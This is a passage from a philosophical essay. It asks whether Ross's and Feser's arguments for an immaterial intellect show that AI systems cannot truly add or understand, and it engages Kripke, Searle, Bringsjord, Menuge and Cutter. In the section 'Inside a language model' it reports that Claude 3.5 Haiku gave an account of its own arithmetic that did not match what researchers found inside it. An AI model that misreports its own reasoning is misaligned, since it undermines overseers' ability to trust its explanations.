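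Feser finds an older version of this view in a distinction that two twentieth-century authors, Francis Parker and Henry Veatch, took from the Scholastic philosopher John of St. Thomas. A material sign, such as smoke for fire or a striped pole for a barber's shop, has a nature apart from what it signifies. One can describe the pole's shape and colors without mentioning barbers, and it might have signified something else or nothing. A formal sign, such as a concept or proposition, has no nature apart from what it signifies. Kripke's skeptic holds a sign fixed and gives it a different meaning. A formal sign can't be held fixed while its meaning changes because, as Feser puts it, "the thought just is its content".

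Parker and Veatch also argued that there must be such signs. People explain a material sign with other signs, as a dictionary explains words with other words. If every sign were material, the explanations would never end. This argument shows that people must understand some things without interpreting them, but perhaps not that these things are a special kind of sign. In his reading of Wittgenstein, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, John McDowell also denies that understanding always requires interpretation. Alexander Miller adds that training in a practice enables people to apply a rule without a further rule for applying it.

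Kripke objected to the view that meaning is a basic state because the nature of that state remained "completely mysterious". He asked how a finite state in a finite mind could settle what to say in infinitely many cases, and how people could be sure that they were in it. Feser replies that this objection assumes that an explanation must reduce meaning to something else, which the view denies. He adds that a mystery is better than an incoherent position.

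That reply does not explain how a finite state could settle infinitely many cases. Ross began to answer this by saying that a function is the form by which inputs yield outputs, not the list of those outputs, so a person can grasp addition without having every sum in mind. This removes the need for an infinite list, but it does not explain how grasping the form settles each case.

Boghossian argues that Kripke's case also has a gap, because Kripke needed to show that irreducible meaning is inherently odd and did not. Boghossian finds irreducible meaning plausible for thoughts but not for words, which is close to Feser's division between formal and material signs. Kripke may not have rejected irreducible meaning himself. Reinikainen quotes his remark that this primitive view "often sounds rather good to me" and concludes that Kripke leaned towards it.

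Someone can accept the sui generis view without accepting that thought is immaterial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of the view's supporters think meaning could vary while everything else stayed the same, but that the view itself does not require this. A materialist could hold that nobody can explain meaning in physical terms, and also that two people who were physically alike, including in their surroundings and history, would mean the same things. Feser would answer that any brain state is at best a material sign, because one can describe it without mentioning what it means. The materialist could reply that the fact that someone means addition is a fact about the whole person rather than about a sign in her brain. Ross also needs his second premise to rule out this position.

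### The content fallacy

Robert Pasnau uses the term "content fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what a thought is like from what it is about. For example, a thought about a red sports car is not itself red. O'Callaghan (2015), in *The Immaterial Soul and Its Discontents*, identifies Pasnau and Joseph Novak as the critics who accused Aquinas of this mistake. Aquinas had argued that the intellect is immaterial because it knows universals, such as circularity, apart from any particular matter. Pasnau did not accuse Ross, but Feser says that others have raised the objection against Ross's argument. They say that even if addition is abstract and exact, it doesn't follow that thoughts about addition are.

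Feser reconstructs both arguments in a form that avoids the fallacy:

1. The objects of thought have a property X, which entails that they are immaterial.
2. Thought itself also has X.
3. So thought is immaterial.

X is universality for Aquinas and determinacy for Ross. The reconstruction is valid, but its second line needs support independent of the first. If X is universality, a critic can point out that the printed word "circle" applies to every circle, although it is made of ink. Feser would reply that the word gets its generality from the people who understand it, while a concept is general in itself. That reply relies on the notion of a formal sign.

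Ross argues that it is self-defeating to deny that people perform definite functions such as addition. This argument concerns people who define addition or deny that anyone performs it, and those people are thinking about addition. A critic can reply that addition could be exact without the act of thinking about it being exact in the same way. For example, "the number of grains of sand on the beach at noon" may pick out an exact number, but someone who thinks of it under that description need have no exact number in mind. Ross held that defining one function means performing another, so defining is itself a determinate act. He would also say that a person who understands addition has more than a description of that sort, and his evidence is again that people are certain they know what adding is. His main examples avoid the objection because they concern the form of what a person does, and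 a man who reasons by modus ponens need not be thinking about modus ponens.

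## The argument applied to AI systems

Ross compared an adding machine to a walking puppet, but he allowed that machines may get the right results "even more reliably than we do". People call what a machine does "adding" because its results match theirs. He also compared the machine to a flight simulator, which trains pilots although nobody in it is flying. His argument therefore gives no basis for predicting how well a machine will perform.

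In his last footnote, Ross gave a shorter argument that machines do not add, because addition applies only to numbers and machines process signals that represent numbers. He said the same of statements, novels and arguments, which would mean that a language model could never handle a statement. But brains process signals too, and a person who adds on paper writes numerals. Ross thought that people, unlike machines, reach the numbers through the numerals, and he needed his main argument to establish that difference.

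### Feser and the *Nature* article

Feser's best-known recent attack on machine intelligence does not use Ross's argument directly. It responds to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* in which four scholars at the University of California San Diego argue that it does. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They call intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates", so they see silicon as no obstacle.

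The four scholars assess the evidence in tiers, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the university. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The next tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. The scholars judged that leading language models had met the first two. They answer the objection that models sometimes state falsehoods by noting that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and whose intelligence nobody doubted.

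Feser (2026) replied on his blog in February, and Catholic World Report published a slightly different version as *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He objects that the definition is circular, because "cognitive" tasks usually means tasks that require intelligence. He says it is also too broad, like a definition of gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one to another. He argues that skill in mathematics or language follows from these abilities but is not intelligence itself, and that a good imitation could show the same skill.

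Feser's case that AI only imitates rests on John Searle's distinction between syntax and semantics. As he uses it, a system is sensitive to syntax if it responds to the physical properties of symbols, and to semantics if it responds to what they mean. He holds that every AI algorithm, including one that learns from data, is sensitive only to syntax. Because the letters "love" usually express the concept of love, a system that tracks the letters can produce text like a person's. On his view, more data improves the imitation without making the system sensitive to meaning.

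Feser compares this to stage magic. The magicians Penn and Teller use sleight of hand, so even if real magic existed, they would not be performing it. He concludes that the methods AI systems use already settle the dispute about AI, so it is not a question of which hypothesis best explains the evidence. He discusses these issues at greater length in chapter 9 of his book *Immortal Souls*.

The comparison with sleight of hand assumes what the four scholars deny. Sleight of hand cannot be magic because magic, by definition, does not work by ordinary means. But the definition of intelligence, even Feser's, does not rule out producing it by ordinary physical means. Neurons also respond to the physical properties of the signals that reach them, so if that is enough to exclude understanding, a brain could not understand either. Feser would accept this and say that people understand because they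 have more than a brain. But then he needs Ross's argument, or another argument for an immaterial intellect, to show that people can understand.

### Bringsjord and the Chinese room

Searle supported his distinction in 1980 with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and sends back other characters. To the people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the man does not. Searle concluded that a computer which follows rules for manipulating symbols does not understand them either. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and still know no Chinese.

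Searle granted that the man in his Chinese room follows one definite set of rules but denied that this amounts to understanding, whereas Ross denied that anything wholly physical follows one definite set of rules. Searle later moved closer to Ross's position when he came to hold, as Feser notes, that designers and users impose computational properties on a physical system from outside. But Searle never concluded that understanding is immaterial, because he thought that brains produce it through their biology.

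Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher who studied under Ross, combined the two arguments in "Mathematical Objects Are Non-Physical, So We Are Too", a chapter in *Minding the Brain* (2023). In Mind Matters News' *Exploring the Mind-Brain Relationship and Challenging Materialism*, he explains that he wanted to go further than Ross, who had argued that thinking is immaterial but was open to the thinker being physical. Bringsjord begins with the objects of thought. A child can point to the numeral 4 in a book, but four strokes would represent the same number, so the number itself is not on the page.

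Bringsjord sets out the later steps of the argument in Mind Matters News' *The Non-Physical Nature of Being*, using the example of quicksort, a procedure for sorting a list. He argues that a student who can work through one written version of quicksort may still not understand it, because understanding means grasping the abstract procedure behind all the versions. He then asks what this grasp consists in, and uses the Chinese room to reply to the suggestion that it consists in manipulating physical symbols. He concludes that the person who understands quicksort is not a physical thing.

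The Chinese room argument alone cannot support that last step. If Searle is right, manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, but some other physical process might be, as Searle believed. Bringsjord needs Ross's second premise to exclude those other processes. He also has to avoid the content fallacy in inferring that the thinker is non-physical because quicksort is.

### AI mathematics as evidence

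Some people who use Ross's argument or similar ones have nevertheless pointed to machines' mistakes. Feser wrote that AI programs can often be "tripped up" in ways that reveal a lack of understanding. In a 2024 interview with Mind Matters News, Bringsjord said that systems like GPT-4 fail whenever reasoning has to be accurate, precise and formal, which he thought strengthened his case.

By the end of 2026, such failures were unlikely to be found in formal reasoning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that on November 23 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. According to Aaronson, the proofs show that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, cannot be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications.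 He adds that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step. Lance Fortnow, who also works on the theory of computation, called the result the year's most important in his field so far in "VP ≠ VNP" (November 2026).

Ross could accept all this. A written proof can be valid whatever produced it, so he could say that the AI systems produced valid proofs without reasoning validly, just as a calculator produces sums without adding. Feser could also give up his remark about mistakes, since he says a system that made fewer mistakes would only be a more convincing simulation. But he can't cite mistakes as evidence that a system lacks understanding while denying that its successes are evidence of understanding.

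The proofs are a stronger objection to one of Feser's supporting arguments for the first premise. He said it is hard to see how people could have developed mathematics without determinate thinking. If he is right about AI, systems with no determinate thoughts have now settled a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than forty years. He could reply that the systems learned from human mathematics, and that a proof adds to knowledge only when somebody understands it. That may well be true of how mathematics began, but the ability to produce new mathematics is no longer a sign of determinate thinking.

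The philosopher Angus Menuge, in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (2025), predicts limits on what machines can do. In one of his tests, a student who has followed the proof that modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood will keep the rule through months of exposure to bad arguments. He says a language model would soon abandon the rule if engineers retrained it on fallacies, and he concludes that the model never saw why the rule holds. But retraining changes the strengths of the model's connections, which is more like altering the student's brain than giving her bad books. A fairer test would show fallacies to a trained model without changing its connections.

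Menuge also argues that a system which learns from examples can justify only rules of thumb, never a truth that holds in every possible case. But AI systems now write proofs of general theorems, which are more than rules of thumb. He could answer, perhaps correctly, that the systems do not see why their theorems must be true, but that is no longer a prediction about what they can do.

### Inside a language model

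Ross wrote that even the most minute description leaves a physical process formally vague. At the time, nobody could look inside a machine that had learned arithmetic from text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "36+59=". One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers had found inside it.

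Nobody appears to have connected this study with Ross's argument in print, but it is a useful test of the argument. The finding rules out some explanations that fit the outputs equally well, such as a stored list of complete answers. A description of the mechanism can therefore narrow the possibilities more than Ross's remark suggests. It does not establish that the model is adding, because the way the model handles two-digit numbers does not settle what it would do with numbers thousands of digits long.

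The pathway for final digits is a harder case for Ross. There are only 100 pairs of final digits, so researchers could in principle test them all, leaving no untested pair on which a rival function could differ. But the coding is still open, as with the logic gate. Suppose someone reads every internal state that the researchers matched with a digit d as standing for 9 − d. The step from 6 and 9 to 5 then becomes a step from 3 and 0 to 4, and the pathway gives the last digit of x + y + 1. The researchers' reading is better because these states are connected to printed numerals, and people use "6" to mean six. The mechanism together with human usage may therefore settle the function, though the mechanism alone does not.

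Feser had already considered the idea that patterns of activity could be concepts. In *Plato's Camera* (2012), the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the basic unit of cognition is a pattern of activation across a population of neurons, and that a conceptual framework is a space of such patterns. He was writing about the brain, but researchers describe language models in much the same terms. Feser replied that Churchland had changed the subject. Churchland himself says that truth, in the usual logical sense, does not apply to these patterns. Feser asks why, in that case, they should count as cognition any more than the secretion of bile does.

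Churchland also compared the patterns to a map of the world. Feser answers that nothing in the lines on a road map determines whether an inch stands for one mile or ten, and that a printed scale only adds more symbols that need interpreting. A map that steers a vehicle is different, because the vehicle's movements show which scale it is using. Activation patterns in a language model are more like the map that steers, since they control what the model does next. To answer this, Feser would have to use Kripke's argument about malfunction and say that nothing physical distinguishes using one scale correctly from using another badly.

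### What would show that a machine has no intellect

Ross's second premise applies to brains as well as computers. He was certain that people add, so he concluded that people are not wholly physical. With computers he reasoned in the other direction, from his certainty that they are wholly physical to the conclusion that they do not add. Both inferences are valid, but someone equally certain that an AI system adds could use the first to conclude that the system is not wholly physical. To apply the argument to AI, Ross needs a separate reason to think that machines have nothing immaterial about them.

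His own tradition offers a possible reason to think that they do. Some Thomists (followers of Aquinas) treat predication as the clearest sign of an immaterial intellect. To say "this is a cat" is to apply a general concept to a particular thing, and chatbots produce such sentences all the time. Thomists usually answer that the sentence is a sign of intellect only if the speaker has abstracted the concept from real cats, and that a chatbot only continues patterns in text. This answer worked best against systems that learned from text alone. Once a system also learns from images, Thomists have to say that it still abstracts nothing from them, which is the point in dispute.

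Feser gives a more general Aristotelian answer in reply to Dillard. On this view, a computer is an artifact and has only the functions that people give it, just as the metal in a watch has no tendency of its own to tell the time. People, by contrast, can have a natural power to reason, as an acorn has a natural tendency to become an oak.

In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, the philosopher Brian Cutter doubts that this excludes machines. He argues that if humans have immaterial souls, and engineers one day build an AI that matches human abilities and is organized somewhat like a human brain, people should assign a probability of at least about 25% to the AI having a soul. He compares this AI to imaginary aliens made of green goo who have language, art and governments. Few people who believe in human souls would confidently deny souls to the aliens just because of what they are made of, and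 Cutter sees no better reason to deny one to the AI.

Cutter answers the objection that an AI is an artifact by arguing that something made for an outside purpose can also have a natural one. If scientists built a dog in a laboratory only because they wanted its ears to flop cutely, the ears would still be for hearing. If they assembled a human embryo molecule by molecule, it would very plausibly receive a soul. An Aristotelian can reply that the dog and the embryo, however they came to exist, are natural substances, meaning wholes with their own internal principle of activity, while a computer is a collection of parts. Cutter then asks how anyone would recognize a natural substance. The signs would include parts that work together, development in response to the surroundings, and intelligent behavior, and a future AI might show all of them.

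Cutter's second argument is that souls may go wherever a body can make use of one. A human body supplies detailed information about its surroundings, a wide range of actions and a memory that helps with reasoning. A rock supplies none of these, but a sufficiently human-like machine would supply them all. Alan Turing suggested something similar in 1950, when he wrote that people who build thinking machines might be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Cutter admits his proposal is speculative and thinks nobody should be very confident either way.

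Cutter suggests a possible source of evidence. Engineers could run the same AI program on two identical computers, with the same starting state and the same inputs. If souls act freely on bodies, the outputs might sometimes differ. Suppose someone begins with even odds that the AI has a soul, and thinks that a soul would make the outputs differ half the time. Different outputs would then show that the AI has a soul, while identical ones would lower the probability to one third. Language models usually use computer-generated random numbers to choose words, so both machines would need the same numbers. Small hardware faults could also produce a difference, so in practice the result would be less decisive than in Cutter's example.

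This test is of little use to Ross, who did not say that an immaterial intellect interferes with the brain in ways that physics could detect. Without such effects, an observer can judge a system only by its behavior and construction, which is also how people judge one another. Dillard objected that if thoughts are immaterial and people observe only one another's bodies and behavior, nobody could know what anyone else is thinking.

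Feser replies that everyone faces this problem, including Dillard, who had suggested that meaning might be physical even if nobody could work it out from the physical facts. Feser adds that on Ross's view there is at least a fact about what another person means. These replies defend Ross, but they make it harder to be sure about machines. If even a person's behavior doesn't settle what they mean, a machine's behavior cannot show that it has no thoughts.

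Feser does not think that the gap between people is real, because he denies that there could be zombies, beings physically just like people but without minds. On his view, anyone with a living human body has a mind. This reasoning covers people because they are all the same kind of thing, but it does not extend to computers, which are a different kind, or to Cutter's aliens. Because computers are artifacts, Feser can still deny that they think. But if he met the aliens without knowing where they came from, he would have to judge them by their behavior and structure.
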